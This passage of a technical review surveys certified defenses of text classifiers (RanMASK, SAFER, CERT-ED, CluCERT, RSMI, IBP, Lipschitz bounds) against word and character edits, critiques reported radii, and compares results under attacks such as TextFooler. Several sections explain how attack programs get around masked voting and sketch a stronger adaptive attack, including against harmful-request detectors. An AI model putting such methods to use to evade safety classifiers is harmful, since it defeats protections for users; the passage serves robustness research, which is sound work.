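Even if we take the reported radii at face value, self-denoising adds at most 0.3 edits to plain masking, and clustering adds about 0.1. The researchers applied the importance ranking to all four methods, so none of these radii is a guarantee for the text an attacker submits. The masking and self-denoising radii could at most cover edits made to the shortened text after the ranking, and only without the β shortcut, which CluCERT also uses. CluCERT's radii don't cover even those edits, because of its filling step and filter. A defender who used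 only the synonym step could calculate a guarantee similar to SAFER's from the overlap between synonym lists, but the CluCERT paper doesn't do this.

The GSM8K results are suspicious for another reason. To certify one edit by majority vote on the problem "Anna has 3 apples and buys 5 more", the defender has to hide the 5 in more than half of the copies, and the model would have to answer 8 in many copies that don't show the 5. CluCERT may avoid this difficulty because a number has few synonyms and may stay visible. The radius of 0.80 for plain masking is harder to explain, unless the model had memorized the problems or the calculation repeated RanMASK's counting error.

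### RSMI chooses its masks from the input

Moon and colleagues' method, RSMI, adds Gaussian noise at three or four of the network's layers and masks the words that most influence the prediction. It finds these words by calculating the gradient for each word, which measures how strongly a small change in the word's vector would affect the result. The idea is that an attacker probably changed influential words, so masking them should weaken the attack.

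RSMI largely avoids the problem of missing words because it masks only two to four words per text, and a review missing four words is still easy to read. It first takes five votes on a copy with the most influential words masked. If these votes are not clear enough, it makes 50 new copies, each with masks placed at random among the leading candidates, and takes another vote. With RoBERTa, its accuracy on unattacked IMDB reviews was 93.0%, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary classifier.

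RSMI's masking adds no certificate. It chooses which words to mask using gradients calculated from the input text, so an attacker can affect the choice. For example, the attacker could insert a conspicuous word that gets masked instead of the harmful edit. RanMASK's formula therefore doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to RanMASK's own variant with non-random masks.

The paper's theorem concerns only the Gaussian noise, and gives a radius in distance between word vectors:

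R = (1/(2σ₁)) × (1 + σ₂²) × … × (1 + σ_L²) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ₁ to σ_L are the noise levels at the L layers. This can't be right as printed, because the radius grows without limit as σ₁ approaches zero, so a network with almost no noise at the first layer would be almost perfectly robust. Cohen and colleagues' radius has σ/2 in place of 1/(2σ₁). At RSMI's setting of 0.4, the printed factor is 6.25 times too large.

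The other factors are also unjustified, because they rely on noise making every layer less sensitive to changes in its input. A layer that doubles its input is just as sensitive with noise as without it, since the noise averages out.

Moon and colleagues' RSMI does not certify any word edits. A valid guarantee would require adding noise at one layer, treating all later steps as the base classifier, and choosing the masks from the same noisy vectors that are then classified. Cohen and colleagues' formula would then guarantee the label as long as the vectors at that layer change by less than a certain radius. To extend the guarantee to words, the defender would still need to show that a word swap moves the vectors by less than that radius. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacked text may fall outside the certified region and describe their evidence as empirical.

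### Small trained models or large prompted ones?

A defender can fine-tune a small model on damaged text or give a large model written instructions, and the published results don't show that the large model is better. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly labelled 92.4% of AG News items with 90% of the words masked. *CluCERT* reports at most 85.0% for Vicuna-7B, a much larger model, across the versions tested. On SST-2, Vicuna reached 91.0%, while RoBERTa fell to chance with 90% of the words masked. The comparison is limited because the masking rates may differ between the tests and Vicuna is several generations old.

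A model's instructions are easier to change than its training. Chen and colleagues detected harmful requests by prompting general language models, which let them adjust the criteria after looking at mistakes. They rejected Llama-3 Guard, a model trained specifically for this task, because it wrongly flagged harmless requests more often in their tests. They report no certified radii for Llama-3 Guard.

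The instructions also determine how the model classifies a nearly blank copy. Chen and colleagues tell the model to answer "safe" if a request is unclear. This reduces false alarms, but a harmful request loses votes whenever the random edits make it unintelligible. A fine-tuned classifier learns how to classify unclear copies from the labels in its training data.

A stronger prompted model doesn't necessarily give a larger radius. With 10% of the tokens masked and the threshold of 46 harmful votes in a million, the average radius was 1.00 for Vicuna-7B, 1.92 for Llama-2-7B and 2.00 for GPT-4o. No one seems to have directly compared these models with a small fine-tuned one on the same texts, at the same masking rate and threshold.

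Chen and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect detector could gain. For each request, they judged how many tokens an attacker would have to remove before nothing harmful remained, since even a perfect detector fails on copies in which the random edits hit all of them. To study longer inputs, they repeated each request up to five times and randomly replaced 25% of the tokens. These are the average results with Llama-3-8B and the same low threshold:

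| Times the request appears | Certified radius | Limit for a perfect detector | Edits that still leave a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

A perfect detector would add only 0.8 to 1.3 edits to the certified radius. When the request appears five times, an attacker could change more than 14 tokens without making the request harmless, but even a perfect detector could certify only about eight changes. This gap comes from the random edits and the certificate, so improving the base classifier cannot close it.

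## How do certified classifiers fare against actual attacks?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% against three edits and still labels 80% of the texts correctly after an attack program changes up to three words in each. Its worst-case accuracy is then between 50% and 80%. Some of the texts in the gap have no harmful edit, but the certification method is too conservative to prove it. The others have a harmful edit that the program failed to find.

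Most published tests do not keep the attacker within the limits of a certificate. The attack programs change as many words as their own rules allow, so accuracy can fall below the certified figure without contradicting the proof. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews using SAFER with BERT. When Moon and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier defended by SAFER on IMDB, its accuracy under TextFooler was 23.8%. The two tests differ in several ways, including that TextFooler can use replacements outside SAFER's synonym table.

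### RanMASK with votes and with averaged scores

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK against TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which substitute words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. All three programs read the classifier's scores and look for edits that lower the score of the correct label. The smoothed classifier used 100 masked copies for each answer. These are the accuracies under attack on AG News, with RanMASK masking 90% of the words:

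| Classifier (RoBERTa) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a defense | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Trained on attacked texts | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
| RanMASK, averaged scores | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
| RanMASK, majority vote | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

With a majority vote, RanMASK has the highest accuracy in every column. The averaged version instead adds up the base classifier's raw scores (its *logits*) over all the copies and returns the label with the highest total. Its average gain over the undefended classifier is 14.2 points, compared with 26.1 for the majority vote, and ordinary training on attacked texts does better than it against two of the three attacks.

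RanMASK was also more accurate under attack on longer news items. With the vote, its accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% on items of 11 to 20 words and 66.3% on items of more than 50. Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer items contain more topic words, so some are likely to stay unmasked. They found no such trend for the film-review sentences in SST-2.

On IMDB, with only 30% of the words masked, averaging did better than voting under both TextFooler (23.5% vs. 18.0%) and BERT-Attack (22.0% vs. 17.0%). All the IMDB percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews, so these differences of about five points could be due to chance.

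### Why votes mislead an attack program

An attack program that changes one word at a time uses the classifier's score to choose which edits to keep. If all 100 copies of a text vote for "sports", and still do after any single word is changed, the score stays at 100% and the program cannot identify useful edits, even if two or three edits together would flip the label. If the classifier averaged logits instead of counting votes, the score for "sports" would fall slightly after a useful edit, and the program could build on that edit.

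Zeng and colleagues used entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote, to measure how one-sided the predictions were at the start of a TextFooler attack. SAFER's average entropy was 0.006, about the same as if one text in nine had a single dissenting vote out of 100 and the rest were unanimous. RanMASK's average was 0.025 at a masking rate of 5% and 0.587 at 90%. The latter is roughly the entropy of a 73-to-27 split between two labels.

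If one-sided votes protect a classifier by hiding its weaknesses, SAFER and lightly masked RanMASK should lose most when the program can see averaged scores. The comparison on AG News, this time with BERT, fits that prediction:

| Classifier (BERT) | TextFooler: vote | TextFooler: averaged | DeepWordBug: vote | DeepWordBug: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% | 78.4% | 31.9% |
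| RanMASK, 5% masked | 68.6% | 13.2% | 77.1% | 23.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 51.9% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 39.6% |

Zeng and colleagues call the comparison with SAFER unfair because SAFER and TextFooler take their synonyms from the same source. The shared source cannot explain SAFER's lead against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings are outside any synonym table.

When RanMASK masks 5% of words, it cannot certify robustness to even one edit, yet its voted accuracy is well above that of the version masking 90%. A developer who tuned the masking rate on voted results alone would choose a classifier with almost no real protection. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaged scores for research, although they expect voting to help in deployment, where it also hinders real attackers.

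Moon and colleagues likewise averaged the logits when they attacked RSMI, to avoid overstating its robustness. In a separate test with BERT on AG News, switching to a vote raised accuracy under TextFooler from 63.2% to 85.4%.

Averaging logits changes the classifier, so the results do not directly measure the robustness of the one that holds the certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* distinguishes a *hard* smoothed classifier, which counts labels, from a *soft* one, which averages scores. The overlap proof also works for a soft classifier if every score lies between 0 and 1, but logits have no upper limit. If the correct label leads by 1 point in each of 99 copies and a wrong label leads by 100 in one other copy, the wrong label has the higher average. A better test would use averaged scores to guide the search and the vote to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

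### Random answers also obstruct the search

Using too few copies can also hide a classifier's weaknesses, because the scores then change at random from one query to the next. Moon and colleagues trained classifiers on randomly masked texts, with one to five words masked per copy, and varied the number of copies used for each answer. With one masked word, the attack success rate was 86.65% for a single copy, 97.95% for five and 100% for fifty. With three masked words, it rose from 70.05% for a single copy to 92.76% for fifty.

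This is the opposite of what real robustness would produce, because more copies should make a smoothed classifier more reliable. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking's robustness comes largely from "attack obfuscation", meaning that the random answers interfere with the attack program. Their conclusion applies most directly to light masking. Masking five words is far too little to certify an ordinary text, and the experiment does not show how much of RanMASK's robustness when masking 90% of words also comes from obfuscation.

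RSMI's two-step procedure, which makes new masked copies when the first vote is unclear, raised its accuracy with RoBERTa under TextFooler attacks from 64% to 74.1%. Moon and colleagues attribute this gain to attackers having more trouble working out which way to change the text.

Randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. If a text's true vote share for the correct label is 0.60, a vote of 100 copies gives that label fewer than 50 votes about 1.7% of the time. An attack that tries 100 such texts has an 82% chance of getting at least one such vote by luck, and it stops as soon as it does. Moon and colleagues ran RSMI another 1,000 times on texts it had misclassified under attack, and most of them got the correct label in each run.

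### Deletion and masking under five attacks

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues attacked their deletion method and RanMASK with the same three programs and two more, Clare and BAE-I, which can insert words. They used 1,000 texts per dataset, 100 copies per vote, and a deletion or masking rate of 90%. In the direct attacks, the program could see the smoothed classifier's scores. The table gives CERT-ED's accuracy under attack minus RanMASK's, in percentage points:

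| Test set | Clare | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | −9.4 | −1.5 | +9.3 | +7.6 | +9.2 |
| IMDB | −3.2 | −10.8 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Spam-assassin | −0.2 | −1.1 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| LUN | +1.5 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| SatNews | +2.0 | +0.5 | +8.8 | +2.8 | +1.0 |

CERT-ED wins every comparison under the substitution and character attacks. It loses only under Clare and BAE-I, which is surprising because its certificates, unlike RanMASK's, cover insertions. The largest loss in the table is on IMDB, where reviews are about as long as the Spam-assassin emails, although Huang and colleagues write that CERT-ED does better on datasets with longer texts.

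RanMASK and CERT-ED are usually much more accurate under attack than the undefended classifier. On Spam-assassin, TextFooler reduced plain RoBERTa's accuracy to 36.2%, compared with 93.9% for RanMASK and 95.5% for CERT-ED. But the gains vary between papers. On AG-News under DeepWordBug, RanMASK was 24.5 points ahead of plain RoBERTa in the original tests and only 4.2 points ahead in these tests.

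Huang and colleagues also ran *transfer attacks*, in which the program first fools the undefended classifier and the researchers then give the altered text to the smoothed ones. These attacks were much weaker than direct ones. On AG-News, CERT-ED's accuracy was 89.7% on transferred TextFooler texts and 56.1% under the direct attack. Because the program never queries the smoothed classifier, a transfer attack avoids the problem of misleading votes, but it also isn't tailored to that classifier's weaknesses.

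The CERT-ED paper reports that CERT-ED did better than RanMASK in 38 of 50 settings, 20 with direct attacks and 18 with transferred ones. However, its table of direct attacks shows only 19 wins, which makes the total 37. Counting wins also gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. For example, the percentages for transferred BAE-I attacks on Spam-assassin are consistent with RanMASK labeling 43 of 47 emails correctly and CERT-ED labeling 42.

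### Time limits favor the slower classifier

Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that was still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. A slow classifier therefore faces fewer queries and looks more robust. Judging by the certification times for IMDB, RanMASK can produce about 2,250 votes in ten minutes and CERT-ED about 9,000.

Clare was also limited to 10,000 queries per text. On AG-News, it made an average of 4,253 queries against RanMASK and 8,891 against CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues attribute CERT-ED's weaker results under the inserting attacks to this difference. On IMDB, most Clare and BAE-I attacks on RanMASK ran out of time. The average Clare attack took 527 seconds against RanMASK, 504 against CERT-ED and 192 against the undefended classifier.

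On SatNews, every Clare attack on either smoothed classifier timed out. The classifiers' reported accuracies under attack, 91.2% and 93.2%, are their accuracies on the original articles, so CERT-ED's two-point lead is not evidence that it is more robust.

The time limit makes CERT-ED's other wins more convincing. TextFooler attacks on IMDB took 302 seconds on average against RanMASK and 173 against CERT-ED, so the limit probably prevented more successful attacks on RanMASK, yet CERT-ED was still slightly ahead. Allowing attacks the same number of queries against every classifier, with no time limit, would make the comparison fairer. Reporting unfinished attacks separately would also show how many texts withstood a complete search.

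### What a suitable attack would need

Standard attack programs search for the most influential words by changing one at a time, which works badly against heavy masking. At a masking rate of 90%, replacing one word can change the vote share by at most 10 points. If the true share is 0.80, the standard error is 4 points for a vote of 100 masked copies and 5.7 points for the difference between two such votes, so the programs rank words largely by chance.

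An attacker who can run the base classifier can do better by using it to label 5,000 masked copies of the original text. Each word is visible in about 500 copies and hidden in the rest, so the attacker can estimate its influence by comparing the correct label's share in the two groups. The same 5,000 copies work for every word. The attacker could then look for combinations of edits, since the vote may not move until several words have changed. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's robustness to drop significantly against programs that change more than one word at a time.

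Attackers who see only the final label would need a *decision-based* attack, which starts from a text that already gets the wrong label and moves it closer to the original. In either case, each success should be checked with a new and much larger vote to rule out luck.

To measure the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, researchers have to limit the attack to the edits that the certificate covers. Wang and colleagues did this for WordDP, and the result cast doubt on its certificates. The useful texts to attack are those that the classifier labels correctly but cannot certify.

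There seems to be no published attack of this kind on RanMASK, CERT-ED or the methods that followed them in 2025 and 2026. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues argue for certificates on the grounds that other defenses often lack guarantees against attackers who adapt to them, and their main results are certified radii and cardinalities. *CluCERT* includes experiments on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, but its main claims concern certified radii and running time. An adaptive attack on CluCERT would be especially informative because the method's importance ranking and filter depend on the text the attacker submits.

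## How do randomized and deterministic guarantees compare on the same tasks?

A smoothed classifier's guarantee applies to a vote and has a small chance of being wrong. Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies an ordinary network, which labels a text in one pass, and its guarantee is certain. Both approaches can certify a text against synonym swaps at every position, so researchers have tested them on the same reviews.

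### A box around the synonyms

Suppose a classifier represents "good" by the vector (2, 1), and the attacker may replace it with "great", whose vector is (3, 2). From a word's coordinates x₁ and x₂, the first layer computes

a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂.

The last layer computes the score b − a − 1.5, and the label is positive if the score is above zero. "Good" scores 0.5 and "great" scores 2.5, so the swap is harmless. IBP tries to prove this without checking each word:

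1. Draw the smallest box that contains both vectors. Here x₁ runs from 2 to 3 and x₂ from 1 to 2.
2. Compute the range of each number in the first layer. The lowest possible a is the lowest x₁ minus the highest x₂, or 0, and the highest is 3 − 1 = 2. In the same way, b runs from 3 to 5.
3. Apply the ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, to both ends of each range. Nothing is negative here, so the ranges stay the same.
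4. Compute the range of the score. The lowest value is 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the highest is 5 − 0 − 1.5 = 3.5.

The lowest score is negative, so the certificate fails even though both words are safe.

The ranges became too wide for two reasons. First, the box contains points such as (3, 1) that match no word, so the range for a extends to 2, although a equals 1 for both words. Second, the last layer combined b = 3 with a = 2, but b is 3 only at (2, 1) and a is 2 only at (3, 1). IBP keeps a range for each number but doesn't record which values occur together, so it can lose precision in this way at every layer.

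In a real text, every word with synonyms has its own box. Jia and colleagues also derived rules for attention, in which a network weighs words against each other. A word's weight is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the other scores are at their minimums. For a product of two uncertain numbers, they multiply each end of one range by each end of the other and keep the smallest and largest results.

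If the attacker may swap only a few words, a separate box for each word covers too much, because the boxes together allow every word to change at once. In their 2019 work on IBP, Huang and colleagues instead start from all the texts with one swap. For a limit of three swaps, they triple each text's displacement from the original in vector space and enclose the resulting points. Every text with three swaps is the average of three of these points, so it lies inside the enclosed region.

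### Training on the bound

IBP proves almost nothing about a network trained in the usual way. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues certified 0.1% of reviews for an ordinary convolutional network (CNN). They therefore trained the network to minimize

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where the worst-case loss comes from the IBP ranges and κ sets how much it counts. Training starts with boxes shrunk to single points and gradually expands them. Starting with full-size boxes lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

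In the example, training might move "great" closer to "good", to (2.4, 1.4). The lowest possible score would then be 0.1, and the certificate would succeed.

Training on the bound raised the CNN's certified accuracy on IMDB from 0.1% to 74.2%. An attack program lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%, so its worst-case accuracy on the reviews tested is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack took over three hours.

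Training for this guarantee lowered accuracy on unattacked reviews from 89% to 81%. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. An LSTM reached a certified accuracy of only 63.0%, possibly because the ranges widen as it processes a long review word by word.

Huang and colleagues could check their certificates exhaustively on short film-review sentences because each sentence had at most 5,136 variants with up to three synonym swaps. The network labelled every variant correctly for 76.5% of the sentences after IBP training, 74.6% after adversarial training and 69.8% after ordinary training.

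The gap was much larger for typing errors. The adversarially trained network was 74.9% accurate against an attack program that could change three characters, but only 25.8% accurate under an exhaustive check. The IBP-trained network was 73.1% accurate under the exhaustive check.

### Why BERT is a problem

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so if each layer only doubled the width of the ranges, they would be 4,096 times as wide after the last layer. Zhao and colleagues tried IBP on BERT and got no usable result because the ranges became too wide.

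BERT also splits words into pieces. A word and its synonym may have different numbers of pieces, so their vectors don't line up and one box cannot contain both. Ye and colleagues say the IBP methods of 2019 do not apply to such models partly because those methods depend on whole-word vectors.

Later methods use tighter bounds than IBP. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) credit Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) with verifying transformers, the network family that includes BERT, against synonym swaps. Bonaert and colleagues use *zonotopes*, which record how the numbers in a network depend on each other.

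In the example, a zonotope describes the box as x₁ = 2.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 1.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. Substituting these into the formulas gives b − a = 3 + e₂, because the e₁ terms cancel. The score then ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, so the certificate succeeds.

Attention multiplies uncertain numbers together and turns scores into weights with softmax, a nonlinear function. These steps do not cancel as neatly, so a verifier has to approximate them, and the errors still build up with depth. Researchers were still developing better methods in 2026, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. None of the head-to-head tests below includes a deterministic certificate for BERT.

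### SAFER against IBP

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER, their smoothing method based on random synonyms, with both 2019 versions of IBP. The attacker could replace every word with a synonym from a known table. These are the certified accuracies:

| Method | Network | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| IBP, Huang and colleagues | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
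| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | – |

On IMDB, SAFER with BERT is 7.61 points ahead of the better IBP result. Only 1.42 points of that gap come from replacing IBP with smoothing on the same kind of network, and the other 6.19 come from replacing the CNN with BERT. Those 6.19 points still reflect an advantage of smoothing, because IBP could not have certified BERT.

The 1.42-point difference amounts to about 18 of the 1,250 test reviews, which is small enough to be due to chance. The IMDB result therefore does not show that smoothing is the stronger proof method for a small network.

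SAFER's lead looks larger on Amazon, but it is less meaningful there. A classifier that always predicts the most common of the five labels would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%, because no attack can change its prediction. Both IBP networks scored below this baseline, and SAFER beat it by at most 5 points.

Smoothing may have a clearer advantage on unattacked texts. SAFER's CNN labelled 88.09% of the original IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 81% for the IBP-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues. These figures come from different papers and depend on the synonyms used in training, but not on which synonyms the attacker may use at test time.

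### Different synonyms, different ranking

The papers define synonyms differently:

| Paper | Permitted replacements | Words that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Up to 8 nearest neighbours, if a language model does not find the new sentence much less likely | All |
| Huang and colleagues (2019) | Pairs from a paraphrase database with the same part of speech | Up to 3 in training, 1 to 6 in tests |
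| Ye and colleagues | All words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, with no stated maximum | All |

Jia and colleagues apply the language-model test only during evaluation, so the network is trained against more swaps than it is evaluated on. The test also makes the permitted synonyms depend on the sentence.

The choice of synonym table affects SAFER because SAFER builds its random replacements from chains of neighbouring words, and swaps within large groups of connected words weaken its guarantee. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words connected by such a chain as the same word, and found that one group would contain 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". That group includes about three quarters of the words that have any neighbours in this table, which probably helps explain SAFER's drop to 69.20% on IMDB with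 these synonyms.

On the same synonyms, IBP comes out ahead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, report these certified accuracies:

| Method | Network | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, original version | CNN | 67.83% | 85.94% | 66.17% |
| IBP, tuned | Larger CNN | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
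| SAFER | BERT | 69.20% | 80.63% | – |
| CISS | BERT | 75.25% | 90.47% | – |
| New word vectors, ordinary training | Larger CNN | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New word vectors and IBP | Larger CNN | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, tuned IBP with a CNN beats SAFER with BERT by 7.5 points on IMDB, whereas the SAFER paper reported SAFER with BERT ahead of IBP by 7.6 points. The comparison somewhat favours IBP, because Wang and colleagues tuned their own networks for certified accuracy but copied the SAFER and CISS results from Zhao and colleagues. For CISS on IMDB, they used 75.25% instead of its best result, 76.45%.

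Reported results vary widely even for a single method. The certified accuracy of IBP with a CNN on IMDB is 74.2% in the original paper, 79.74% in the SAFER paper, and 67.83% or 76.73% in this one. A certified accuracy from one paper is therefore weak evidence of how a method would rank in another.

### Moving the synonyms closer together

The new word vectors in the table address the first source of looseness, the size of the box. For each word, Wang and colleagues find the largest gap to any of its synonyms along each coordinate and add up these gaps. Training shrinks this total. It also pushes randomly chosen non-synonyms away until they are a set distance apart, because otherwise all words could end up with nearly the same vector.

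The certificate is still ordinary IBP, so it gives the same guarantee with the same certainty. It covers any combination of swaps from the table for a CNN whose filters read two, three or four words at a time. Wang and colleagues also report that the method generalizes to synonyms outside the table, but this is an experimental finding that no certificate covers.

Adding the new vectors to IBP raised certified accuracy on IMDB by 8 points, far more than the 1.42-point gap between SAFER and IBP on a CNN. With ordinary training, the new vectors reached 72.37% certified accuracy, but only because Wang and colleagues stopped after one pass through the training data. Further ordinary training lowered it.

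### Lipschitz bounds for edit distance

IBP needs a short list of replacements. If the attacker may write any word at any position, every box must contain the whole vocabulary, so all texts of the same length have the same boxes. IBP also assumes that the number of words does not change.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid both limits with a *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a network's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Here, a unit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one character. If the correct label's score leads a rival's by m, and one edit can change the lead by at most G, the certified radius for that rival is

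⌊m/G⌋.

For example, a lead of 2.6 with G = 1 gives a radius of 2. The text's radius is the smallest radius over all rivals.

G is the product of one constant for each layer. The first constant is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. The second is the sum of the filter's strength at each of its positions, because a filter that reads ten characters at a time reads each character in ten positions. The last is the size of the difference between the two labels' output weights. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below.

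This guarantee holds with certainty, requires only a single pass, and covers insertions and deletions. The experiments apply it to character-level CNNs with one convolutional layer. On AG-News, the best such network labelled 74.80% of the original texts correctly. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% against one character edit and 13.93% against two. A classifier that always predicts the same one of the four topics would have a certified accuracy of about 25%.

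In an exhaustive check of every one-edit variant, up to 85,686 per text, the network classified all variants correctly for 62.07% of the AG-News items. The Lipschitz bound therefore failed to certify about 23% of the items even though they were safe. But computing the bound took 0.0097 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 seconds for a version of IBP that handles insertions and deletions.

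The constraint on G also lowers accuracy a lot. On SST-2 validation sentences, accuracy was 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with constrained training. Always predicting the same label gave 55.7%.

Randomized deletion gives a stronger guarantee than deterministic certification on AG-News. The deletion method in *CERT-ED* had a median radius of 3 word edits, and one character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so the method certified at least half of the news items against any single character edit. However, it needed a much larger network and 5,000 copies of each text, and its guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

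Abad Rocamora and colleagues give several reasons why their bound does not extend to transformers. Changing one character can alter how a model splits the text into tokens, and the bound would have to account for this. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Growth bounds

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound how fast a network's output can change with its word vectors, and how fast that rate itself can change. Training reduces both bounds, for CNNs and for LSTMs that read the text in both directions. If the attacker changes the j-th input number by δⱼ, their theorem limits the change in an output to

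Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where Mⱼ is the largest possible first derivative and Tⱼₖ the largest possible second derivative.

The second term makes this guarantee weaker. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum alone is a valid bound on the change. With one input, M = 1, T = 2 and δ = 0.5, the output can change by at most 0.5, but the theorem's bound is 0.75. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the slope at the original text, which is often much smaller than the maximum.

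For the LSTM, the bounds also cover only the last step in each direction. That step takes in one word and a summary of the words read before it. A swap earlier in the text changes the summary, and the bounds for a single step do not limit that change.

The paper's headline figure is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics. This is the CNN's accuracy under an attack program, not a certified accuracy, and it counts only texts that the CNN had already labelled correctly. The CNN labelled 63.3% of all texts correctly before the attack, so it labelled about 57% correctly under attack. By the same calculation, the earlier version with only first derivatives labelled about 49% correctly under attack, so the gain is about 8 points rather than the reported 23.4.

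The experiments by Bouri and colleagues do not show how many texts their training method can certify, though the method may well be useful.

### Voting without random copies

A defender can also take a vote without randomness, for example by dividing a 43-word news item into ten fixed groups. Words 1, 11, 21 and so on go in the first group, and words 2, 12, 22 and so on go in the second. The base classifier labels each group separately, with all the other words masked, and each label counts as one vote.

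Each substituted word belongs to one group, so r substitutions can change at most r votes. The label is safe if

votes for the top label − r > votes for the runner-up + r.

A vote of nine to one gives a radius of 3. The proof works for any deterministic base classifier, including BERT. The guarantee is certain and needs only the ten passes that produce the prediction.

Random masking can certify more edits from the same share of votes. If each random copy shows four of the 43 words, the radius is 4 when 90% of the copies agree and 6 when they all agree. With the ten groups, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 4, because an attacker who knows the groups can change one word in each of five groups and control half the votes. With random masking, only 40% of the copies show any of the five changed words, because some copies show several of them.

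If words are grouped by position, inserting one at the front moves every other word into a different group. The defender can prevent this by grouping words by spelling and showing the classifier one group at a time, with no gaps where the other words were. An insertion or deletion then affects only one group. A substitution can affect two, because it removes a word from one group and may add one to another. A nine-to-one vote among the groups therefore certifies the prediction against three insertions but only one substitution.

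The main uncertainty is how accurate a voter of this kind would be, since the tests described above do not include one. RanMASK's results suggest that four visible words are often enough to recognize a news topic, but ten votes average out fewer mistakes than thousands do.

The table compares the main approaches. Its accuracy loss for SAFER combines figures from two papers, and its loss for masking and deletion is *AdaptDel*'s result on Yelp.

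| | IBP | Lipschitz bound | SAFER | Random masking or deletion | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is certified | The network | The network | The vote | The vote | The vote |
| Certainty | Certain | Certain | 99% per text | Usually 95% per text | Certain |
| Passes to certify a text | 2 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1 per group |
| Models reached | Small CNNs and LSTMs; transformers with tighter bounds | One-layer CNN | BERT | RoBERTa; GPT-4o with a very low vote threshold | Any, in principle |
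| Attackers covered | Listed synonyms, at every position if needed | A few character edits of any kind | Listed synonyms, at every position if needed | Any words, up to the radius; deletion also covers insertions and deletions | Any words, up to the radius; insertions and deletions if spelling decides the groups |
| Accuracy on unattacked texts | 89% to 81% (IMDB) | 87.2% to 66.6% (SST-2) | About 89% to 88% (IMDB, CNN) | 69.3% to 57.0% (Yelp) | Not measured |
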